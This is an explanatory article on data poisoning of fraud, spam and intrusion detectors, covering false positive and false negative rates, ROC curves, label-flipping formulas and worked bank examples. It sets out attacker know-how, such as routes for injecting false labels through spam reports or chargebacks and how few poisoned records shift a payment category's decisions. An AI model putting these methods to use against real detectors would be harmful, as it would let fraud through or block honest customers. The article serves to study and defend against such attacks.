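# How data poisoning shifts false positive and false negative rates, and what each kind of error costs

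## Detectors, their two kinds of error, and data poisoning

Data poisoning means deliberately altering or adding to a machine-learning model's training data to change what the model does. Its first targets were detectors, which are programs that pick out harmful cases, such as fraudulent card payments, spam, malware or network break-ins, from a stream of mostly harmless ones. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), researchers developed the first known poisoning attack in 2006 against a system for recognising computer worms, and attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

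A fraud detector can miss a theft (a false negative) or block an honest payment (a false positive). Corrupted training data can increase either kind of error, and sometimes both, but the two are rarely equally harmful. The harm an attack does therefore depends on which error it increases, by how much, and how harmful that error is where the detector is used.

### The four outcomes

Most detectors work with probabilities. A learning algorithm fits a model to past payments, each with features (the amount, the country, the time since the last purchase) and a label, fraud or legitimate. The model then estimates the probability that a new payment is fraud. The bank picks a decision threshold, t, and flags every payment whose estimated probability is at least t. It may refuse a flagged payment, ask the customer to confirm it, or pass it to an investigator.

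By convention a "positive" is a case the detector should flag and a "negative" is one it should let through. Suppose a bank handles one million payments, of which 10,000 are fraudulent, and its detector produces these counts:

| | Fraudulent (positive) | Legitimate (negative) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,800 frauds caught | 35,640 false alarms | 41,440 |
| Let through | 4,200 missed detections | 954,360 rightly let through | 958,560 |
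| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

A false positive, or false alarm, is a harmless case that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 35,640 out of 990,000, or 3.6%. A false negative, or missed detection, is a harmful case that the detector lets through. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful cases that it lets through, here 4,200 out of 10,000, or 42%. Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of harmful cases that it flags, here 58%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 1%.

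Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are harmful. Here it is 5,800 out of 41,440, or 14%, so about six alarms in seven are false. That looks odd beside an FPR of 3.6%, but the two figures have different denominators. For every fraud there are 99 honest payments. The detector flags 3.6% of those 99, about 3.6 payments, and it catches 0.58 of a fraud. In general,

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × FPR).

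When harmful cases are rare, this fraction depends much more on the FPR than on the FNR. Halving the bank's FNR, from 42% to 21%, would raise precision from 14% to only 18%, while halving its FPR would raise it to nearly 25%. For half of all alarms to be genuine, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.6%.

Security researchers know this as the base-rate problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considers a small computer network that logs a million records and suffers two intrusions a day, with each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusive record would need an FPR of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At an FPR of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson makes clear that the intrusion figures are assumptions. His evidence on how people respond to false alarms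 comes from studies of other settings, such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most operators lose trust in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

Overall accuracy hides all of this. The bank's detector classifies 96% of payments correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would get 99% right. Precision changes with the fraud rate, even without an attack. If fraud fell to one payment in a thousand, the detector's precision would drop to 1.6% with the same FPR and FNR. The FPR and FNR do not depend directly on the fraud rate, so they are better measures of an attack's effect.

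### The ROC curve and the choice of threshold

With a given model, a bank can lower one error rate only by raising the other. If it lowers the threshold t, the detector flags more of both fraudulent and legitimate payments, so the FNR falls and the FPR rises. The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots the detection rate against the FPR for every possible threshold. It runs from the point where the detector flags nothing and both rates are zero to the point where it flags everything and both are 100%. Scores that carried no information would give a straight diagonal line between these points. The further the curve rises above that diagonal, the better the model separates fraud from legitimate payments. Poisoning can move a detector along its curve, much as changing the threshold would, or lower the whole curve.

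Where on the curve a detector ought to sit depends on costs. Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a missed detection, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Take a payment with probability p of being fraudulent. Flagging it costs c_FP if it turns out to be honest, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × c_FP. Letting it through costs c_FN if it turns out to be fraud, an expected p × c_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

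(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN,

and solving for p gives the threshold

t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives this derivation. It also shows that correct decisions can be assigned zero cost without loss of generality, because any table of four costs can be converted to an equivalent one with zeros for the two correct outcomes. After that conversion, only the ratio of c_FN to c_FP matters.

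If a false alarm costs 5 euros and a missed fraud costs 100, the cost ratio is 20 and the threshold is 5/105, or about 4.8%. Among 21 payments exactly at the threshold, on average one is fraudulent and 20 are honest. Flagging them all costs 20 × 5 = 100 euros in false alarms, and letting them all through costs 100 euros for the one missed fraud. If both errors cost the same, the threshold would be 50%.

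With a threshold of 4.8%, the bank flags many payments it believes are honest. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, uses card payments to show that refusing a large transaction can be rational even when it is most likely legitimate. In his example, the bank loses the full amount of any fraud it approves and earns 2% on any honest payment it approves. Refusing an honest payment costs it 20 dollars, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it 20 dollars. The threshold is then about 15% for a payment of 100 dollars and below 4% for one of 1,000 dollars, so using a single threshold for all payments is a simplification.

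The formula also works only if the probabilities are right, and often they are not. Naive Bayes models, a simple family long popular in spam filtering, tend to rank cases correctly but put their probabilities too close to zero or one, as Elkan notes. For such models he recommends finding a working threshold by trial. The mix of classes in the training data can also distort the probabilities. Fraud is so rare that developers often train on a sample with a larger share of it. If they use equal numbers of frauds and honest payments, a score of 90% corresponds, at a true base rate of 1%, to a probability of only about 8%. Elkan proved the general correction, which multiplies the model's odds of fraud by the ratio of the true base-rate odds to the odds in the training set. A bank that applied the 4.8% threshold to the uncorrected scores would stop payments with as little as a one-in-two-thousand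 chance of being fraudulent, even if the threshold was exactly right for the costs.

### What counts as poisoning

NIST defines a poisoning attack as one in which the adversary controls part of the training data and inserts or modifies records. In label flipping, the simplest form, the attacker assigns records the wrong class without changing their features, for example by labeling a fraudulent payment as honest or the reverse. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker cannot change the labels but can still choose which records to supply. Both kinds can be targeted, to cause errors on chosen cases, or untargeted, to cause errors in general.

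Poisoning is meant to change the detector itself, whereas evasion disguises a harmful case at the moment of use. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview drawn from work on abuse at Google, gives an example of each from Gmail. One spammer noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several identical parts of a message, so he hid a list of reputable web domains in an earlier, invisible part, hoping the filter would count them in his favour. This evasion left the filter unchanged and could help only the messages that used it. Other spammers tried poisoning by reporting masses of spam as "not spam", so that the next version of the filter would be more likely to let such mail through. If this works, later messages need no disguise.

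### How outsiders reach the training data

An attacker can usually poison a detector's training data without breaking into a database. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a study of one common type of classifier, notes that attackers usually cannot reach an existing training set but can often add new data to it. Detectors need a steady supply of new data because fraud and spam keep changing, and much of that data comes from people the operator does not know.

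User reports are one source of labels. Gmail's sender reputations and learned rules both relied heavily on clicks on the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons, according to *The War Against Spam* by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen. People click only when the filter has made a mistake, and many never click. If fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam report it, most of that spam can enter the training data as legitimate mail unless engineers select the examples carefully. The labels are therefore fragile even when every user is honest. Some people also manipulate the filter deliberately. Bursztein counted at least four large attempts to shift the Gmail filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, though he gives no figure for how far it moved. He also saw people file false reports against legitimate content, sometimes to hurt a competitor.

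In payments, the equivalent of the spam button is the chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank takes back the money for a disputed charge. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods (2020)* describes a chargeback request as the usual trigger for labelling a payment as fraud, and puts the typical delay at nearly a month. Some frauds are never labelled because the cardholder does not notice them. Other payments are wrongly labelled as fraud because customers dispute charges they made themselves, which the industry calls first-party fraud. According to a Visa report, this accounts for 21% of merchants' chargebacks. An opinion piece in The Paypers, a trade publication, argues that firms lump these disputes together with real theft and that this makes their models worse. These customers are trying to get their money back, not to corrupt a model, so this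 is not poisoning in the strict sense, but it does show that an outsider can add a false fraud label to a bank's records by disputing a charge.

Some firms buy labels or take them from a shared service, which moves the vulnerability to the supplier. NIST points out that anyone can submit files to the platforms where security companies exchange malware samples. Antivirus signatures or other outside methods then label the files, so submitters choose what gets labelled, though they do not choose the labels directly. NIST also warns that an adversary with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for training.

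A less obvious way to poison a detector is through its own past verdicts. Investigators can check only a small part of the alerts, according to *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues (2022)*, and for payments that raised no alert the bank learns the truth only if a customer complains. A bank that retrains on such records has to fill in the missing labels, and the easiest way is to use the old model's decisions. A fraud that raised no alert and no complaint is then labeled an honest payment. Refusing an honest purchase is an equally lasting mistake, because no chargeback can then confirm or disprove the suspicion. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) warned in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that continuous training gives an adversary the chance to shape how a model changes, and that such gradual attacks may be hard to notice.

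All these routes have limits. Careful hand-labelling stops the attacker from choosing the labels, and a large flow of honest data dilutes whatever the attacker sends. It therefore takes experiments to find out how much influence an attacker needs, and the answer varies a good deal with the model and the kind of attack.

### Integrity and availability attacks

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) provides the standard way of sorting these attacks by the error they cause. An integrity attack causes missed detections, so that harmful cases get past the detector, as when a virus author wants a virus to pass the filter. An availability attack denies people the normal use of a system, "usually via false positives" (false alarms). The paper's hypothetical example is a merchant who wants a security system to block a rival shop's customers as intruders. Each kind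 can be targeted or untargeted. For example, an attacker might want a filter to send one particular email to the spam folder, or most of the victim's legitimate mail.

This division fits payment fraud fairly well. A thief gains nothing when a bank refuses honest customers, so they have good reason to prefer missed detections. Someone who wants to hurt the bank, or a shop that depends on it, may well prefer false alarms.

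The meaning of "availability" has varied, however. In their 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues defined an availability attack more broadly, as one that causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes effectively unusable. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which shares several authors with the earlier two papers, gives the broad definition in its list of attack types and the false-alarm definition a few paragraphs later. NIST's current usage is closer to the 2006 definition, in that availability poisoning degrades a model's performance overall. One of NIST's examples is an attack on detectors that guard industrial plants, which operators often retrain on data from the running plant. The poisoned detector misses a real attack, which would count as an integrity violation under the 2010 scheme. The name of an attack therefore doesn't reliably show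 which error rate has risen, and a study that reports only a loss of accuracy doesn't show it either.

One kind of damage can also lead to the other once people react to it. Huang and colleagues describe a spammer who poisons a filter until it hides large amounts of legitimate mail. The user gets tired of hunting for lost messages and switches the filter off, which lets all the spam through.

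## How evenly spread label errors move the threshold

Label flipping is easiest to analyse when the wrong labels are spread evenly, meaning that a record's chance of being mislabelled depends only on its true class. An attacker who flips labels at random within each class causes such errors. A short formula then gives the change in both error rates. It also implies that the model still ranks payments from least to most suspicious as well as before, and that only the threshold is wrong.

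### The formula

Let a be the share of harmless training records that carry the label "harmful", and b the share of harmful ones that carry the label "harmless". Take all payments with some particular combination of features, and let p be the fraction of them that really are fraudulent. Fraud labels in this group come from two places. The frauds make up a fraction p of the group, and 1 − b of them keep their correct label. The honest payments make up 1 − p, and a fraction a of them carry a false fraud label. The fraction of the group with a fraud label is therefore

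(1 − b) × p + a × (1 − p) = (1 − a − b) × p + a.

A model learns only from the labels it is given, so if it has enough data and can fit them well, it will output this number instead of p. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues give the same derivation in *Learning with Noisy Labels* and include deliberate corruption among the possible causes of wrong labels. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2020) state the result in exactly this form in *Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels*.

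The learned probability never falls below a or rises above 1 − b, so the wrong labels squeeze the whole scale into a narrower range. Suppose the bank goes on flagging every payment whose learned probability is at least t. It then flags a payment when (1 − a − b) × p + a ≥ t, which is the same as

p ≥ (t − a) / (1 − a − b).

The poisoned detector with threshold t makes the same decisions as a clean detector with the threshold on the right-hand side, as long as a + b is less than 1. If a + b is greater than 1, the labels are wrong so often that the model ranks honest payments above fraudulent ones.

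If the only wrong labels are frauds marked as honest, the right-hand side becomes t / (1 − b), which is higher than t. The detector then flags a payment only on stronger evidence, so missed detections rise and false alarms fall. If the only wrong labels are honest payments marked as fraud, the right-hand side becomes (t − a) / (1 − a), which is lower than t, so missed detections fall and false alarms rise.

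The two kinds of label error move the threshold in opposite directions, and they cancel exactly when a / (a + b) equals t. At a threshold of 50%, equal flip rates in the two classes therefore leave the threshold unchanged, as long as each rate is below 50%. For a bank with a threshold of 1/21, the errors cancel only if b is 20 times as large as a.

### A worked example

The bank's FPR of 3.6% and FNR of 42% follow from a simple model of payments. Each payment has a score that summarises its features. Legitimate payments' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, and fraud scores follow the same curve centred on 2. One payment in 100 is fraudulent, and the cost ratio is 20, so t is 1/21 (4.8%).

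By Bayes' rule, a payment with score s has odds of (1/99) × e^(2s − 2) of being fraudulent. A probability of 1/21 is equivalent to odds of 1/20, which a payment reaches at a score of 1.80. About 3.6% of legitimate payments score higher, and 42% of frauds score lower. For any other effective threshold u, the cut-off score is 1 + ½ ln(99u / (1 − u)), and the two error rates follow from the normal curves in the same way.

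Now suppose the bank trains on a million records with the same mix, 10,000 frauds and 990,000 honest payments, and an attacker flips some of the labels:

| Wrong labels | Records flipped | Effective threshold | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.8% | 3.6% | 42% |
| 50% of frauds marked honest | 5,000 | 9.5% | 1.5% | 57% |
| 1% of honest payments marked fraud | 9,900 | 3.8% | 4.6% | 38% |
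| 4% of honest payments marked fraud | 39,600 | 0.8% | 19% | 13% |
| 95.2% of frauds marked honest (b = 1 − t) | about 9,500 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 4.8% of honest payments marked fraud (a = t) | about 47,000 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Hiding half the frauds would make the detector look better on some common measures. In a million new payments, false alarms would fall from 35,640 to about 15,000, while missed frauds would rise from 4,200 to about 5,700. Accuracy would rise from 96% to 98% and precision from 14% to 23%, so a bank that tracked only those two measures would not see that the detector was missing more frauds.

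False fraud labels raise the FPR slowly at first and then sharply. The first 1% raises it by one percentage point, the next three raise it by 14, and the last step, from 4% to 4.8%, raises it from 19% to 100%. Most honest payments have a very small probability of being fraudulent, so the detector flags large numbers of them only when the effective threshold is close to zero. Small amounts of ordinary labelling error therefore do little harm. If a fifth of the bank's fraud labels were really honest purchases that customers had disputed, a would be about 0.25%, and the FPR and FNR would move only to 3.8% and 41%.

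Making the detector flag nothing takes about a fifth as many flipped records as making it flag everything, because frauds are rare. It isn't necessarily easier, since the attacker would have to control the labels of 95% of all known frauds, whereas controlling the labels of fewer than 5% of the honest payments would be enough to make the detector flag everything.

### Why the ROC curve stays the same

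The formula changes the probabilities but keeps their order, provided a + b is less than 1. Any threshold on the learned probabilities therefore selects the same payments as some threshold on the true ones. This means the clean and poisoned detectors can reach the same pairs of FPR and detection rate, so they have the same ROC curve. With t fixed, they operate at different points on that curve.

Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues give the general proof in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013). They were trying to distinguish neutrons from gamma rays, not studying attacks, and even a laboratory cannot produce a pure sample of either. They also warn that a threshold chosen by treating mislabelled data as correctly labelled will be wrong except in special cases.

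The bank can correct for these label errors by moving the threshold with the same formula as the probabilities, from t to (1 − a − b) × t + a. If half the frauds are labeled honest, it should lower its threshold from 4.8% to 2.4%. If 4% of honest payments are labeled fraud, it should raise the threshold to 8.6%. In each case, the new threshold restores the original 3.6% and 42% without retraining. Natarajan and colleagues derived the corrected value for a 50% threshold, (1 − b + a) / 2. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2018) later extended the theory to a wider family of performance measures in *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels*.

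The bank will seldom know a and b, but it can choose the threshold by trying different values on a set of correctly labelled records. This takes far fewer records than training a model, because the bank has only one number to set. Pfahler, Bunse and Morik (2021), in *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification*, call the threshold "the only difficulty" in this kind of learning and recommend using a small clean set where one exists, though none does in their own field, gamma-ray astronomy. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) similarly uses a small audited dataset to estimate the rates of label error and a large unaudited one to estimate the probabilities.

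The labels used for checking do have to be right. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen honest payment. In the example it is 0.92. If 1% of honest payments carry fraud labels in the test data too, there are 9,900 false frauds beside 10,000 real ones. About half of the supposed frauds are then honest payments, which outscore other honest payments only half the time. The measured AUC drops to 0.71, although the model ranks payments as well as before. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved the formula behind this drop, which gives the AUC on mislabelled data, in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. A bank that saw the lower AUC might discard a good model that only needed a new threshold.

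How much harm the flips do depends on how the bank sets its threshold. The shifts in the table are large because the bank holds t fixed. Suppose it instead set the threshold equal to the share of training records labelled fraud, which minimises the average of the FPR and the FNR. The flips change that share by the same formula as the probabilities, so their effects cancel out and the bank gets an FPR and an FNR of about 16% each, whatever a and b are. Menon and colleagues show that this average is essentially the only measure with complete immunity to such flips. Minimising it suits a bank only if the bank wants to give the two rates equal weight, and at a cost ratio of 20 it does not.

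Another bank might ignore probabilities and pick whichever threshold flags 3.6% of the payments labelled honest. False fraud labels would then have no effect, because every payment still labelled honest is honest. Hidden frauds would distort the count slightly, because a few of the flagged payments labelled honest would be fraudulent. With half of all frauds hidden, the true FPR would be 3.3% and the FNR 43%, compared with an FNR of 57% for the bank with a fixed t.

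### Where the formula fails

The assumption that errors are spread evenly is usually the first to fail. Suppose an attacker labels half of the fraudulent foreign payments as legitimate and leaves the domestic labels unchanged. A foreign payment with an 8% chance of being fraudulent then gets a learned probability of 4% and ranks below a domestic payment with a 5% chance. No single threshold can correct this ranking, so the ROC curve is lower.

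*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) shows that a 50% threshold remains correct if the chance of a flip varies with the features but is the same for both classes. Any other threshold has to change from payment to payment. For example, a threshold of t = 1/21 would have to rise to 6.6% for payments with a 2% flip rate and to 13.8% for payments with a 10% flip rate. The ranking can still be correct if the errors gather around the ambiguous cases, as one might expect from honest human labellers, and meet some further conditions. In the paper's test on handwritten sixes and sevens, flipping about 16% of the labels, mostly on hard-to-tell digits, reduced the accuracy of a simple linear model only from 99.6% to 98.7%. Flipping 30% reduced it to 94.5%.

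A deliberate attack can do far more damage than the formula predicts. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), an attack relabelled 48 trucks as cars in a sound classifier's training data, affecting 0.5% of all records and roughly a sixth of the trucks. Under the formula, a 50% threshold would have acted like a 60% one, and the classifier would have missed only borderline trucks. Instead, it classified about 96% of trucks as cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the data, so misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy by at most about three points, which *Poisoned Acoustics* describes as within the normal variation between training runs.

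The formula also describes a model with unlimited data. With a finite amount, wrong labels add random variation even where they leave the ranking intact in principle. Suppose the bank wants to distinguish a kind of payment with a 1% fraud rate from one with a 5% rate. If 4% of honest payments carry fraud labels, the two rates appear as 5.0% and 8.8%. The gap is nearly as wide as before, but the bank needs about 2.4 times as many records to detect it with the same confidence. If half the frauds are hidden instead, the rates appear as 0.5% and 2.5%, and the bank needs about twice as many records as it would with correct labels. This hardly matters for common kinds of payment, but the poisoned model may rank rare ones in the wrong order.

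Finally, the model may be too simple to fit the true probabilities. *An Average Classification Algorithm* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) recounts an extreme example, a theorem of Long and Servedio. The data sit at three points in a plane, and a line through the origin separates the classes perfectly. Yet if an attacker flips labels at any rate above zero, equally in both classes, a large group of standard training methods will choose a line that does no better than guessing. These methods penalize a mistake more heavily the further it lies on the wrong side of the line, so a few flipped records far away can pull the line towards them. A more flexible model avoids the problem. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that a training method also avoids it if its penalty for mistakes grows in strict proportion to their distance from the line and its reward for correct answers grows in the same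 proportion.

Simple models can also perform poorly on data less artificial than three points in a plane. *TabPFN* (2025), a study of a pretrained model of that name for tabular data, used simulations to compare several classifiers on clean and mislabelled records. Linear discriminant analysis, which draws a straight boundary, had no robustness to wrong labels in one of the two settings, and did badly in the other because the true boundary was curved. The TabPFN model got only slightly worse when records were mislabelled.

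### Measurements of random label flipping

Most experiments flip labels at the same rate in both classes and classify at a threshold of 50% or its equivalent, where the formula predicts no change. Some results nearly match this prediction. Natarajan and colleagues trained a support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes by the widest possible margin, on a standard two-dimensional test problem. It classified 90.8% of cases correctly with clean labels, 90.6% with a fifth of the labels flipped and 88.5% with two fifths flipped.

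Intrusion detectors did much worse in a study from Birmingham City University. In *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*, Paracha, Arshad and colleagues flipped 5% to 25% of the labels at random in four security datasets and trained six kinds of model on each. The decision tree, which sorts cases through yes-or-no questions, was affected most overall. With 15% of the labels flipped in a set of about 82,000 network records, its accuracy fell by 15.04% and its FPR rose by 14.85%.

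If those are percentage points, they are almost exactly the increases expected from a model that memorises its training data. A tree that keeps splitting the data until it has isolated every record will repeat the wrong labels on similar new cases. Its FPR rises by about a and its FNR by about b, here 15 points each. A new threshold can't fix this, because such a tree outputs only zeros and ones. The formula fails here because the model is too flexible for its data, the reverse of the problem with three points and a straight line.

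The study's results for nearest-neighbour models support this reading. These models classify a case by a vote among the k most similar training records. With 25% of labels flipped in BotDroid, the smallest dataset, accuracy fell from 97.5% to 69.3% with three neighbours, but only from 96.7% to 88.7% with 15. The other three datasets showed the same pattern. Using more neighbours gives a better estimate of the share of fraud labels among similar cases, which is the quantity in the formula. Random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, also lost less accuracy than single trees. With 15% of labels flipped, the forests' accuracy fell by 8.5% on the network records and by 5.2% on BotDroid.

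Paracha and colleagues report one result that looks like a shift along the ROC curve. Between flip rates of 20% and 25% on one dataset, the SVM and a naive Bayes model lost 35% of their accuracy while the FPR and recall both rose. Equal flip rates should not cause that at a 50% threshold. The authors attribute it to overfitting, but the simple shape both models impose on the data might explain it just as well. The finding deserves some caution because the paper reports identical attack success rates for these two models at every flip rate on all four datasets, which is very unlikely to be right.

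Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, found a wider gap between linear models and random forests. They used 8,000 training images from each of two ten-class collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, and gave 5%, 10% or 20% of the images a randomly chosen wrong label. The random forest never lost more than 0.75 points of accuracy, while logistic regression lost up to 7.1 points and a linear SVM up to 6.6.

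Here too a perfect learner would lose nothing, because random errors spread over nine wrong classes leave the right class the most likely one. The losses therefore reflect how well each model handles limited data and a restricted boundary shape. The study reports no FPR or FNR because its tasks have no harmful class. It also used a single random seed, so differences of about a point may be chance. For example, the linear SVM lost slightly more on the clothing images with 10% of labels flipped than with 20%.

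The ten classes in that comparison were of similar size. When class sizes are uneven, samples mislabeled at random can outnumber the real members of a small class. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) used 8,054 malware samples from seven families, ranging from 53 to 4,360 samples each, and flipped the same share of labels at random in each family. If the flipped labels from the largest family were spread evenly over the other six, a 10% flip rate would give the smallest family more mislabeled samples than real ones.

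*Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) found that gradient-boosted trees, which add small trees one after another to correct earlier mistakes, resisted evenly spread label errors. Stopping training early helped because the later trees start to fit the wrong labels.

This robustness would not protect a bank with a low, fixed threshold. An attacker might flip 5% of labels at random in both classes, the lowest rate in the 2026 comparison. A model that learned the resulting probabilities perfectly would then estimate at least a 5% chance of fraud for every payment. Its decisions would stay the same at a threshold of 50%, but it would flag every payment at the bank's threshold of 4.8%.

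## How poisoning concentrated on chosen cases changes the model

An attacker rarely needs errors on every payment. A thief who buys gift cards with stolen card numbers only needs the bank to let gift-card purchases through, so the thief can concentrate all the poisoned records on those purchases. The formula for evenly spread errors then no longer applies.

### The effect of a single record

Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of detector, shows how a single training record affects a model. The model multiplies each of a payment's features by a weight and adds up the results. This sum is the payment's log-odds of fraud, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability of fraud. Log-odds of −2 correspond to a probability of 12%, and log-odds of −4 to 1.8%. The bank's threshold of 1/21 corresponds to log-odds of −2.996, so the bank flags payments with log-odds of about −3 or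 higher.

Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the model's error on the training records. Let x be the features of one record, y its label (1 for fraud, 0 for legitimate) and p the probability of fraud that the model currently gives it. The record's contribution to the gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest, is x × (p − y), as Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, set out. A training step goes the opposite way. With a step size of η, the record changes the log-odds of some other payment z by

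η × (y − p) × (x · z).

The last factor measures how similar the two payments are by multiplying their matching features and adding up the products. The record's label therefore sets the direction of the change, upwards for fraud and downwards for legitimate, and its features determine which payments it affects. A record that has nothing in common with z does not change z's score. This is rare in practice, because most logistic models include an intercept, a feature that equals 1 for every payment. Each record then moves all scores a little, and usually moves those of similar payments more.

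Training ends when all the records' contributions to the weight update, together with any penalty on large weights, cancel out. Poisoned records upset this balance, and the weights shift until the other records' contributions change enough to restore it.

### Gift cards and train tickets

Suppose the model has one weight for each type of payment and no other features. Two payments then have a similarity of 1 if they are the same type and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the step size is 0.1 and each poisoned record causes one step. We leave out the effect of the clean data for now.

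Gift-card purchases start at log-odds of −2, and the bank flags them. The thief adds gift-card records labeled "legitimate". The first record lowers the log-odds by 0.1 × 0.12, or 0.012. Each later record lowers them by less, and close to −3 the drop is only 0.005 per record. It takes about 137 records to reach −3, where the bank stops flagging gift-card purchases.

Train ticket purchases start with a log-odds score of −4, so the bank lets them through. Someone who wants to hurt a ticket seller adds ticket records labeled "fraud". The first record raises the score by 0.1 × 0.98, or 0.098, about eight times as much as the thief's first record did. Ten records bring the score to −3.03, and the eleventh takes it over the threshold.

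Both attackers moved a score by one unit, but one needed over ten times as many records as the other. A record's effect is proportional to y − p, the gap between its label and the model's estimate. The model already gives gift-card purchases an 88% chance of being legitimate, so one more legitimate label has little effect. A fraud label on a train ticket is almost as far from the model's estimate as a label can be, so it has nearly the largest effect a record can have.

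The bank would see no change in its decisions until a score crossed the threshold. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a similar jump. Relabelling 56 or 113 of 1,134 attack records as benign caused no missed attacks. Relabelling 170, or 15%, made the detector miss 38.7% of attacks, while false alarms fell. Unstable training may have contributed to the jump, since the clean model's accuracy varied widely from run to run.

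Clean data makes both attacks harder. Suppose the training set holds 1,000 clean gift card records, 119 of them frauds, and 1,000 clean ticket records, 18 of them frauds. If the bank trains the model fully, without a penalty on large weights, the model's estimate for each type is the share of that type's records labeled as fraud.

| Poisoned records needed | To let gift cards through | To flag train tickets |
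|---|---|---|
| Added, with no pull from clean data | about 137 | about 10 |
| Added to 1,000 clean records | 1,500 | 32 |
| Relabelled among 1,000 clean records | 72 | 30 |

The large asymmetry affects only added records. Relabelling a record changes y by 1, so it has an equally strong effect in either direction. When the thief relabels a gift-card fraud as legitimate, a weak downward pull replaces a strong upward one. The remaining difference, 72 against 30, arises because the gift cards' fraud rate has to move further (from 11.9% to 4.8%) than the tickets' (from 1.8% to 4.8%).

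This is also why the example does not contradict the counts for evenly spread flips, where making the detector flag nothing took about a fifth as many records as making it flag everything. Those attackers relabelled existing records, so each flip had the same effect, and the totals differed because frauds are rare. To make the detector flag one type of payment, an attacker needs to falsely label only about 3% of that type's records.

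### Why a new threshold does not repair the damage

As in the earlier example of foreign payments, concentrated poisoning changes the model's ranking and therefore its ROC curve. Suppose the bank's million payments include 5,000 gift-card purchases, 600 of them fraudulent, and the thief pushes their scores below the threshold. The FNR rises from 42% to 48%, and the FPR falls from 3.6% to 3.2%. Raising the threshold would also move the rates in these directions, but if the bank raised it until the FPR was 3.2%, the FNR would be only about 44%, because the bank would release the least suspicious of the flagged payments first. The other four points or so come from the worse ranking.

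Both error rates can also rise at once. Suppose a second attack pushes 20,000 train ticket purchases, 360 of them fraudulent, above the threshold. The poisoned detector now misses 600 gift-card frauds that the clean one caught and catches 360 ticket frauds that the clean one missed, which raises the FNR to 44.4%. It stops blocking 4,400 honest gift-card purchases but starts blocking 19,640 honest ticket purchases, which raises the FPR to 5.1%.

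No single threshold can undo this, because train-ticket purchases now score higher than gift-card purchases, although gift-card purchases are more than six times as likely to be fraudulent.

### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

To study the worst that an attacker could do, researchers usually write the attack as an optimisation problem with two levels:

choose the poisoned records P to maximise A(w*), where w* are the weights that minimise L(D ∪ P, w).

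D is the clean training data, L is the model's training error and A is whatever the attacker wants to increase. The inner problem is the developer's ordinary training, and the outer problem is the attacker's choice of records within some budget. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, uses this form to describe many attacks that otherwise look different.

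Finding the most damaging set of poisoned records is hard because each candidate set produces a different trained model. Even if the attacker can only flip labels, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. Random flips can do far less damage than the most damaging set, as Cinà and colleagues point out, so the experiments with random flips are weak evidence about the worst case.

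The choice of A decides which error rate moves. An attacker who wants missed detections can measure the model's error on harmful cases only, and one who wants false alarms can measure it on harmless cases only. With overall error as the objective, the result depends on the mix of cases, because

overall error = base rate × FNR + (1 − base rate) × FPR.

When 1% of payments are fraudulent, one percentage point of FPR adds 99 times as much to overall error as one point of FNR. An attacker who maximised overall error on the bank's real mix of payments would therefore cause mostly false alarms. On a test set with equal numbers of fraudulent and honest payments, the two rates would count equally. Most attacks maximise a smooth substitute for the error rate, so these ratios are only a rough guide.

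In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) compared two attack objectives against logistic regression trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. An attack meant to cause errors of any kind nearly doubled the overall error rate with less than 6% poison, and the increase was similar for most digits. An attack meant to make the model misclassify eights as threes raised the error rate on eights from about 20% to 50% with less than 4% poison. The error rate on threes rose slightly, and the rates for other digits hardly changed.

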